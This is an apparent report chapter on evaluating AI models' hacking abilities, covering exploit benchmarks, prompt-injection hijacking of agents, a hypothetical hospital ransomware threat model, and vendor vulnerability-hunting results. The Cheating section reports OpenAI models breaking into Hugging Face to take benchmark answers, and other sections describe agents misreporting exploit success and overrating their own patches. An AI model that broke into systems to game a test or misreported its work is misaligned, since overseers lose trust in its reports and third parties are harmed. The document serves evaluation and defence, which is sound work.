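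### Smart contracts and the price of an exploit

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The contract holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules, with no bank employee reviewing the payments. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) notes that exploits often cause instant and irreversible losses. Researchers can copy a blockchain into an isolated simulation and count exactly how much an agent would have stolen, whereas for most other software they would have to guess what a flaw is worth.

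Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents in 2025 on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited since 2020. Each agent had eight attempts per contract and up to an hour per attempt. Together, ten models exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of those attacks were public before the models finished training, so the models may have learned them from their training data. On contracts that attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs, three models together succeeded on 19 (55.8%) and took up to $4.6 million.

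Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so it depends heavily on which high-value contracts were in the sample. But counting dollars reveals a difference in ability that a success rate would not show. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked many more places with the same flaw.

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm these abilities could enable. That seems too strong, because the agents received only contracts with a known exploitable flaw, while a thief would have to find such contracts and compete with other thieves.

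In a separate, more realistic experiment, the researchers gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. That is a poor return, but the search was crude and examined every contract. A real attacker exploited one of the two flaws four days later.

In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues reported results on 12 newer exploits. Mythos Preview reproduced all of them and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the amount taken has recently been doubling every 0.7 months. Progress is clearly fast, but a few large contracts can dominate the total, so 12 are too few to support a precise growth rate.

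### When the agent is the target

An agent's security depends on several layers. In written testimony to the US Congress, the Frontier Model Forum's director lists the model, the harness around it, the environment where it runs and the tools it can use (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

Software that runs AI models and answers requests to them had 212 disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, Help Net Security reports. Nearly a quarter of these flaws either left an interface open without a login or let an outsider send requests through the server. Gateways, which pass a company's requests on to AI services, are especially attractive to attackers because they can hold the keys to those services, as well as private messages and source code.

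An attacker who hijacks an agent may not need a capable model, because the victim's agent supplies the ability. The capabilities that make an agent more useful to its owner also make it more dangerous when someone else controls it. The assessor therefore has to test how often the agent follows planted instructions and find out what it could access if it did.

Meserole describes a "lethal trifecta" that makes theft of private data more likely. The three parts are that an agent can read private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside. An email assistant often does all three. Removing any one of them makes theft harder, but also makes the assistant less useful. Other kinds of harm remain possible, because a hijacked agent with no outside connection could still delete files.

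### A worked example: a regional hospital

In this invented example, an attack causes a regional hospital to lose its patient records for three weeks, divert ambulances and postpone operations. The example resembles a scenario by Murray and colleagues in which mid-level criminals exploit a small organisation's internet-facing software, encrypt its files and threaten to publish them.

The actor is a criminal group of eight people who want money. They rent ransomware from another gang and can adapt published exploits, but they have never found a flaw themselves. Only two of them are good at moving through networks.

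The target is a hospital with 300 beds and four IT staff. Its doctors log in from home through a remote-access server with a known flaw. The fix came out six weeks ago, but the hospital has put off installing it because that would interrupt the service. Six weeks is about the median delay in Verizon's figures.

The assessor assumes that an unreliable exploit for the flaw is already public, that nobody watches the hospital's security alerts at night, and that restoring everything from backups would take weeks. The group uses an open-weight model, so no developer can cut off its access. For a closed model, the assessor would also have to say whether the group could get around the model's safeguards.

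| Stage | What the group can do now | What a model could change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Quickly find many organisations with the flawed server | Little, apart from sorting them by ability to pay |
| Entry | Use the public exploit, which sometimes crashes the server | Make the exploit more reliable |
| Wider access | Spend about ten days of a skilled member's time | Do most of the work under supervision |
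| Effect | Copy records and run the rented ransomware | Little |

The group's bottleneck is gaining wider access after it breaks in. It could enter hundreds of organisations, but it has only two people who know what to do next, so they work on richer victims. Until now, the hospital has been safe mostly because attacking it wasn't worth ten days' work. Meserole expects automation to weaken this kind of protection for small, poorly funded operators in healthcare, water, energy and local government.

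Suppose each skilled member works 250 days a year and four in ten intrusions succeed. With an agent, an intrusion takes only two days of a person's time, but the agent is clumsier and only two in ten succeed:

- Without the agent: 2 × 250 ÷ 10 = 50 attempts, of which 20 succeed
- With the agent: 2 × 250 ÷ 2 = 250 attempts, of which 50 succeed

The agent is half as likely to succeed as the people it replaces, yet the group has two and a half times as many victims. An assessor who compared only success rates would conclude that the model was no threat. The real increase might be smaller, since the group would also have to negotiate with more victims and collect more payments, and either task could become the new bottleneck.

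To test the model, the assessor could recruit people about as skilled as the group's experienced members. They would start with access to one machine in a simulated hospital network while defenders watched for them. Some would have the model and others would not. The assessor would record how far they got, how many hours they worked and how often the defenders noticed them. The assessor should decide beforehand what result would count as removing the bottleneck, for example if people with the model worked half as many hours and were not detected more often.

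A fully automated test on the same network would cost less but would only show what the agent can do alone. Testing whether the model can discover new flaws would add almost nothing here, because the group doesn't need new flaws.

The assessor has to specify in the threat model which harms count, although calculating the expected harm is a separate task. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, but acknowledge that cyberattacks can lead to deaths. A threat model for a hospital needs to list delayed treatment separately from financial losses. The assessor should also revise the model when the facts change, for instance when someone publishes a reliable exploit that makes it easier for less skilled groups to break in.

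### Gaps to look for in a published assessment

Many assessments concentrate on novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds mostly concern help for people with little skill and generally don't address highly skilled, well-resourced groups, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. The hospital's attackers fall between these two groups, and the model helps them mainly by saving time. Readers should therefore check whom the assessor had in mind and what those people could already do. A finding of "no significant uplift" for students doesn't show that professionals would gain nothing.

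Others give too much weight to unknown flaws, which nearly every company in the Forum's survey treats as a major warning sign. These reports usually cover newly discovered vulnerabilities at length, but include very little about old ones, stolen passwords or what happens after entry. The available tests make this gap easy to miss. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, judged benchmark coverage "very limited" for most stages between preparing an attack and achieving its goal. They add that incident reports often describe the final damage but not how AI helped at each step. A lack of known cases therefore doesn't show that AI is useless in the middle of an intrusion.

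Testing only whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities can miss the attack skills it is best at. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, it succeeded on 6.25% of the tasks that involved exploiting vulnerabilities and 40% of those that involved skills such as avoiding detection. The test had only 50 challenges and the model is now old, so the exact percentages matter little.

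A report may also consider only deliberate misuse. All nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues model have a human attacker, which suits their stated subject, but a full assessment would also need to cover accidents. To do so, an assessor can keep most of the six parts and replace the attacker with an ordinary user. If the hospital's own agent is repairing a failed backup, for example, the relevant obstacle is the limit on its access, and the assessor tests whether the agent stops and asks or looks for a way around that limit.

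Some published frameworks don't describe how a model's abilities could lead to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 11% for risk modelling, partly because its framework didn't explain step by step how the model might help an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) finds that evaluation frameworks have begun to cover attackers, but not yet systematically.

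A reader can check a report by matching each test to a stage of a named attack and looking for stages that have no test. Developers have good reason to withhold technical details that would help attackers, but they can still name the type of actor and target, the bottleneck, and the result that would have changed their decision.

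## Testing whether a model can find and exploit a flaw

When a threat model's bottleneck is finding or exploiting a flaw, assessors usually test models with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts under the same rules. The people who build and run a benchmark make choices that can double or halve the percentage score without any change in the model, so two scores may not be comparable.

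### How a benchmark task is built

A task needs a target, typically an old version of a real program that still contains a known flaw. The task's builders decide which of the target's protections to leave on. One protection in modern systems randomizes the memory addresses of a program's code and data so that an attacker can't predict them. Models score much higher when such protections are off.

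The builders also decide what to tell the agent. It may get only the running program, or also the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. If the agent is given the flaw, the task tests only exploitation, not discovery. Smaller hints have a less consistent effect. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) told agents where in the code to look, and the agents' repairs improved in three of five test environments.

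The agent's tools come from the harness, so a score measures the model and harness together. The budget limits how long the agent can work, how many steps it can take or how often it can try. It can also affect how two models compare. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares two of the company's models on ExploitBench, the browser-engine benchmark mentioned earlier. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber when each had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

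Finally, the agent has to prove that it succeeded. In a capture-the-flag task, it retrieves a hidden string (the flag) that it could only reach by breaking in. A program can check the string, but the string doesn't show how the agent got it. Other benchmarks accept a crash as proof, which is much easier to achieve, or have someone grade a written report. OpenAI used graded reports in one internal test, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol. The company thinks this is because Cyber sometimes wrote shorter reports, which would mean the test partly measured writing.

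### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 targets built from real flaws that the software's maintainers have since fixed. University researchers designed the benchmark and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have co-authors on the paper. The targets are 520 ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, 185 versions of V8 (the Chrome component that ExploitBench also uses) and 193 versions of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

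The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It has to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code, and use it to read a flag on a separate machine. It has one attempt of up to two hours. Each model ran in a coding harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, without special tools for writing exploits. The agents could download standard software packages but not search the web.

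A run counted as a success only if the model captured the flag and a second AI agent, after reading the record of the run, judged that the exploit used the flaw supplied in the task. The researchers ran the main test with standard defences off, then switched them on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Successes repeated with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
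| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5% of the targets and GPT-5.5 on 13.4%. But GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws, while Mythos Preview exploited 12 and no other model exploited more than one. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as the best sign of advanced ability, because the kernel's memory is hard to predict and an agent learns little from a crash.

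The highest percentage a model could reach is unknown. It may be below 100%, because nobody has a working exploit for every target and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. All the runs together, including some longer ones, succeeded on 239 different targets, so at least 27% of the targets are exploitable.

The defences stopped most of the exploits. With them on, Mythos Preview's successes fell to 5% of all targets and GPT-5.5's to just over 2%. These lower figures matter more when assessing attacks on up-to-date systems. The higher figures are still useful as an early warning, because a model that can write the basic exploit may later learn to get past the defences.

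Successful exploits were fairly cheap to produce. Running GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per target, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark, which is roughly $260 per successful exploit. An attacker couldn't necessarily get a useful exploit for $260, because the flaws in the benchmark already had fixes and the defences were off.

### When the agent uses a different flaw

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags with exploits that the judge rejected, and Mythos Preview captured 69 that way. Usually the agent found a more powerful flaw near the one it was given and switched to it. Less often, the agent decided that the flaw it was given was useless and searched the program for another.

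The scoring rule makes a large difference. If only the intended flaw counts, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 targets. If any flag counts, the lead shrinks to 16, and GPT-5.5's score rises from 13.4% to 23.4%.

Wang and colleagues chose the strict rule partly because it compares models on the same problem, and partly because defenders often want to know how dangerous one particular flaw is. It suits a threat model in which attackers derive exploits from patches. An attacker who only wants to get in doesn't care which flaw works, so the looser rule is a better measure of overall danger. Its weakness is that old versions of popular programs contain other flaws that are now public, and a model's training data may describe them. It is best to publish both numbers, as Wang and colleagues do.

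Results under the strict rule also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 runs. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the experts every time, while the Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high, but two mistakes are too few to estimate by how much.

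### OpenAI's later scores

OpenAI has since published higher ExploitGym scores. In June 2026 it reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for the specialised GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. In November it reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026).

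These figures can't all be on the same scale. OpenAI's 25.95% for GPT-5.5 is almost twice the 13.4% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model. A longer run, or a rule that accepts any flag, could explain the gap. The June and November figures are also inconsistent. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6 Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5 Cyber, yet the newer model's 32.1% is lower than the older model's 39.5%. In the same post, OpenAI said it had moved to a "new internal implementation" of the benchmark, which probably explains the inconsistency.

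The comparison between 32.1% and 48.5% is more trustworthy, because OpenAI published the two scores together to measure progress between models. It suggests that the newer model exploits about 50% more flaws. But the 48.5% and Mythos Preview's 17.5% don't establish that GPT-6 Cyber is nearly three times as capable. OpenAI also trains its Cyber models specifically for this kind of work and ran the test itself, so it would be valuable for an outside group to run the test under the original rules.

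### Flaws that nobody has published

When a model exploits a publicly known flaw, it may be reasoning about the code, or it may be recalling an advisory, someone else's exploit or the fix. Testing it on a flaw that nobody has written about mostly rules out recall.

In an October 2026 study, Heldt and colleagues tested whether models could find and exploit flaws in five software environments. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unfixed during the tests. The fifth was a protocol variant they built themselves. Seven combinations of model and harness tried both to exploit and to repair the software, with three hours per task. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 using programs they had written, without an AI judge.

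| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments and lower in two. This doesn't show that AI favours attackers, because the two scores aren't directly comparable. An attack needs to work only once, while a repair has to stop the attack and keep the program usable. The researchers also picked software they knew well, so the five environments are not a representative sample.

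Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 on attacks, and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged 0.593 and 0.519. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 0.133. Refusals may explain part of that score, since the model declined most advanced attack requests in OpenAI's own tests.

The same study included 209 flaws that were already public. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked 167. Heldt and colleagues warn that these tasks also differed from those with unpublished flaws in difficulty, models and scoring, so the difference in results may not be due to memory alone. Opus 4.7's results show how much the scoring can matter. It passed 80% of these attack tasks but under 1% of ExploitGym. The study passed an attack if it reproduced the visible signs of an exploit, whereas ExploitGym required full control of a program.

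Heldt and colleagues also checked whether repairs held up against other exploits. They looked at 524 stretches of testing in which a defending agent's software had stopped the original exploit and did not change between tests. In 92 of these (18%), at least one other exploit succeeded. Some of the stretches came from unfinished work and many from the same continuing session, so the 18% is not a failure rate for finished patches. Still, blocking the original attack is weak evidence that a program is safe.

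In another part of the experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but the rules also gave it the win if the patch broke the program. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks. The agents also judged their own repairs poorly. They described 12 of their scored repairs to the unpublished flaws as complete, but nine of those earned less than full marks.

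This weakens Schneier's argument that defenders gain because they fix the flaws they find. The argument holds only if the fixes work, so an assessor should test AI-written patches against new attacks before counting them as a benefit.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on narrow tasks that each require a particular skill and on simulations of whole networks. GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had seen similar strength in Mythos Preview and concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

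A model's success rate on narrow tasks shows little about how hard the tasks were, so AISI also estimates a time horizon. This is the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which the model has a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%. A tester finds out how long experts take on each task, records how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the curve passes through 50% at four hours, the model's 50% horizon is four hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

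The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, which may be only a few minutes. It also applies only to tasks like those in the test, which usually have a clear goal and no defenders.

Testers can then plot horizons against models' release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double. This estimate becomes unreliable once the best models solve nearly everything. Suppose the horizon rises from two hours to four in six months, and the next model, six months later, solves almost every task in a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours. The model's success rate no longer falls to 50% within the range of task lengths tested. If the new horizon is 12 hours, the latest doubling time is 3.8 months. If it is 40 hours, the doubling time is 1.8 months, and testers can't tell from this suite which is right. They need longer tasks to find out whether the new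 model marks a lasting change in the trend or a single jump.

### Counting models instead of flaws

Forescout, a company that sells security products, tested about 50 models to see whether progress extends beyond the best-known ones. They included commercial and open-source models and some from the criminal underground. In 2025, 55% of the models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2026 all of them completed the research tasks and half produced working exploits on their own.

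Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 performed best, and Forescout says they could find and exploit flaws without elaborate instructions. DeepSeek 3.2, a cheaper open model, could handle the basic tasks, and running all the test tasks on it cost less than $0.70.

Forescout measured the share of models that can produce an exploit, while a benchmark like ExploitGym measures the share of flaws that one model can exploit. Opus 4.6 was among the best in Forescout's test but succeeded on only 15 of ExploitGym's 898 targets, so Forescout's tasks were probably much easier. The company's remark that these models exceed human ability seems too strong as a general claim, and Forescout benefits when customers worry about AI attacks. Its results are most useful as evidence that basic skills have spread to cheap models that no developer supervises.

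### Memorised answers

Memorised answers raise a model's score but show little about how it would handle a new flaw. Memorisation is most likely when the tasks and their solutions have long been online. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. It also notes that some older models' results had to be lowered because the models had seen the answers.

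A good report separates results on flaws published before the model's training ended from results on later ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version built from flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have done better on the public version partly because it remembered those flaws from its training, although the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

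### Too small a budget

Limiting a model's time or reasoning makes it look weaker than it is. At ExploitGym's two-hour limit, 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos Preview's had not finished. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept finding exploits well after the second hour, without levelling off. Opus 4.6 had found nearly all of its exploits, about 15, within the first 30 minutes, so more time would widen the gap between the two models. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 models also did better on ExploitGym when they reasoned more.

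As with a whole intrusion, a single-attempt score may understate the danger because an agent can retry. If each attempt has a 10% chance of exploiting a flaw, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

The best evidence of whether a larger budget would raise a model's score is a graph of successes against time or money. If the line is still rising at the end, the score is a lower bound. If the report gives results for only one budget, the next best evidence is the share of runs that hit the limit.

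### Refusals that look like inability

A refused task usually earns no points, just like one the model couldn't do. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times and GLM-5.1 refused 23 times, even though the researchers had arranged access without the developers' usual filters. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, so the same model would have scored zero. The filters blocked 88% of the attempts before the agent had used any tools.

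Two closely related models show the same effect. OpenAI built GPT-5.6 Cyber on top of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly to make it refuse less. In OpenAI's test of advanced attack requests, the Cyber model completed 95.0% and Sol only 1.5%. Sol completed 2.0% even with the filters off for approved security workers. A gap this wide mostly reflects refusals, though Sol may also lack some of the Cyber model's skill. On another OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra refused every task while GPT-6 Cyber solved 95%, according to IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*.

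Opus 4.7 did worse on ExploitGym than the older Opus 4.6 because it often declared a flaw unexploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each target, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. It is hard to tell whether it misjudged the flaws, was unwilling to exploit them, or gave up too early.

An assessor needs results with safeguards on, which describe the product the public gets, and with them off, which describe what an attacker could do after getting around them. Testers should count refusals separately and state whether they used a version of the model that refuses less often. If a report gives a low score but neither of these details, readers can't treat the score as evidence that the model is safe.

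### Cheating

An agent can also pass a test by getting hold of the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the solutions to the ExploitGym benchmark. The break-in showed real attacking ability, but any points the models earned with stolen solutions would not have measured the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

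Finding cheating usually requires reading the record of the run, because cheating rarely shows in the final score. The record may show, for example, that an agent submitted a flag without having built an exploit. Evaluators should therefore report who read these records, how many they read and how many successes they rejected. ExploitGym's judge also rejected runs in which an agent had reproduced a known public exploit.

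### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it no longer shows which is better. This can happen within months. OpenAI's models went from 27% on the company's capture-the-flag tasks in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The security vendor Penligent reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on OpenAI's advanced set.

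Saturation hides differences between models even before scores reach 100%. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, OpenAI reports 85.6% for GPT-5.5 Cyber and 81.8% for GPT-5.5, a gap of less than four points. The same two models were more than 13 points apart in OpenAI's June results on the harder ExploitGym. A new model may therefore look only slightly better because the test has little room left at the top.

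### What private suites can fix

Irregular keeps its tasks private so that models can't learn the answers. Its Atomic Tasks each test one basic skill, such as analysing a network protocol. The best models scored near zero on the hard ones until mid-2025 and about 60% by late that autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better harnesses as well as better models. Even private tasks can become too easy to distinguish the best models, though. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were already strong on many of the Atomic Tasks. Their results still differed on Irregular's longer scenarios, where Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%.

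Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes the company's newest test suite, which uses real phones, databases and other systems with their defences on. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. Each challenge sets the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, and the agent chooses how to reach the goal. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand and corrects the estimate after seeing how models do.

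The testers also record partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score would miss. For example, they install an app with an unusual name on a phone. If a model that should only have access to the browser mentions that name, it has probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the goal.

Real systems change, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September, which makes the test easier for a model tested later. Irregular therefore says that models are comparable only if they were tested at the same time and on the same version of the suite.

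Outsiders can't inspect private tasks or repeat the tests, so they have to trust the company that runs them. Irregular also works with the developers whose models it assesses, as it did with OpenAI for *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Heldt and colleagues, who also test models on unpublished flaws, reduce the need for this trust by publishing anonymised scores that anyone can recalculate and letting other researchers apply for controlled access to the tasks.

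## Testing a model on software in everyday use

AI developers also test their models on current versions of browsers, operating systems and other programs that people use every day. Nobody knows beforehand where the flaws in these programs are, so a model can't do well by repeating memorized answers. The maintainers can fix whatever flaws it finds, so the test is useful for more than evaluating the model.

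A test on software in everyday use can't produce a percentage score, because nobody knows how many flaws the model missed. The number of flaws it finds depends on how much code it searched, how much its developer spent and who had searched the code before. Above all, the number depends on what counts as a flaw, because developers publish figures for everything from suspected flaws to repaired ones.

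### From suspicion to repair

Testers first choose a target and decide which parts of it an attacker could reach. Agents search those parts for candidates, which are places where the code may be flawed. A person or another agent then tries to reproduce each flaw by making the program misbehave in the predicted way. If that works, they judge the flaw's severity by what an attacker would gain and what access the attacker would need first. They then report it privately, sometimes with a proposed patch. By convention, finders publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner.

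A team at Arizona State University (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar procedure on several operating systems and other software. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports about 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel, of which just over 20 have CVE numbers so far. One flaw had been in the kernel for more than four years despite constant automated testing, and the fix changed a single line. Exploiting the flaw was much harder. The agent failed for two days to get past one of the kernel's defences, until a human expert suggested a way.

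Anyone publishing a count of flaws should state which stage it refers to. A candidate is only a model's unconfirmed report. A reproduced flaw is real but may be harmless. An exploitable flaw gives an attacker something useful, and the best proof of that is a working exploit. A severe flaw would cause serious damage if exploited. A fixed flaw has a patch, but it remains open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

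### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. The company said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws. According to its technical account, many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

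Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives the first detailed figures. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. One partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can't check these figures, because the figures mostly concern the partners' own code.

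In Anthropic's search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, Mythos Preview proposed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. When Anthropic reported these results, reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This estimate is reasonable if the 1,752 are typical, but too high if the reviewers started with the clearest cases.

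By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The company gave three reasons for the low number: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, and many maintainers were already overloaded.

The first reason should matter less over time, but the later figures don't show repairs catching up. The table covers open-source flaws of every severity.

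| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Fixed, as a share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 | 8.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 | 4.3% |

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the May figures for reports and fixes. The September row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), which compares Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual flaws. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He repeated the comparison in November, and Infosecurity Magazine reports the results in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

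The ledger probably misses some fixes, since it showed 202 in September while Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421. The choice of denominator matters even more. Infosecurity Magazine divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and puts the share below 0.5%, although the correct figure is 0.57%. That share is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because most of the candidates have never reached them. In October Anthropic said its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and that it didn't have enough people to go faster. The 4.3% figure is a better measure of repair, but it is low partly because Anthropic sent more than half of the reports after Garrity's September check.

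The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticizes the May update in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. But withholding them makes the totals hard to verify, so counts by outside reviewers and maintainers deserve more weight than the model's own.

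### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran a set of agents on the newest version of the Linux kernel. It published the results on 4 November and identified the model as GPT-6 Cyber the next day. The fullest press account is Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

The first agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. Others searched those parts and proposed 2,308 candidates within 12 hours. More agents then tried to trigger each candidate on an isolated virtual machine. For the most promising flaws, they wrote exploits that worked with a normal system's protections switched on. They produced 1,169 exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many relied on the same flaws, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct ones.

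| Stage | Flaws | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% |
| Exploitable for full control | 948 | 41.1% |
| Exploitable and already patched in the main Linux code after ten days | 61 | 2.6% |

Some of the candidates that the agents failed to reproduce may still be real. Only 3% of them came from a mistaken analysis, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

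All 948 exploits require an attacker who can already run code on the computer, as Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) points out. They therefore help an attacker gain more access after getting in, but not get in. That is still serious on a server that many people share, and OpenAI advises assuming that a well-resourced attacker with any account on an out-of-date system can take full control of it.

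The agents sometimes wrongly reported success. In an early run they claimed 200 exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. The same thing happened in ExploitGym, where it mainly affected the score. Here it could also mislead the maintainers, who might patch the assigned flaw and leave the one the exploit used. OpenAI added an independent check and has people review every exploit and patch before it sends them out.

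The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage charges, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. In July, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,090 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*. The newer model produced nearly six times as many exploits for less than two and a half times the cost. These figures exclude the reviewers' pay, which matters because people are the scarce resource in this work.

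OpenAI also estimates that the 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million at the prices two hacking contests have paid. Those prices reflect how rare such exploits used to be, and nobody would pay them for all 948. A smaller test is more informative. It used an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a reward programme for exploits against a specially hardened Linux kernel. In 2026, kernelCTF had accepted 26 exploits of this type for unknown flaws. OpenAI's agents produced 21 at a cost of $32,936, although Google has not accepted them.

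### Where the press accounts differ

ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports 1,726 reproduced flaws instead of 1,724. The lower number is almost certainly right because it matches the 74.7% that other accounts give.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* claims only that the company generated patches for 948 flaws, though TechRadar reported in its headline that the model "found and patched" nearly 1,000. Ten days after the run began, Linux maintainers had put patches for 61 of the flaws into the main code and were preparing patches for another 43.

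People were already discussing 299 of the 948 flaws in public when the analysis ended. That number is also easy to confuse with the 304 findings that OpenAI considered critical and sent to maintainers, each with a proposed patch, as reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

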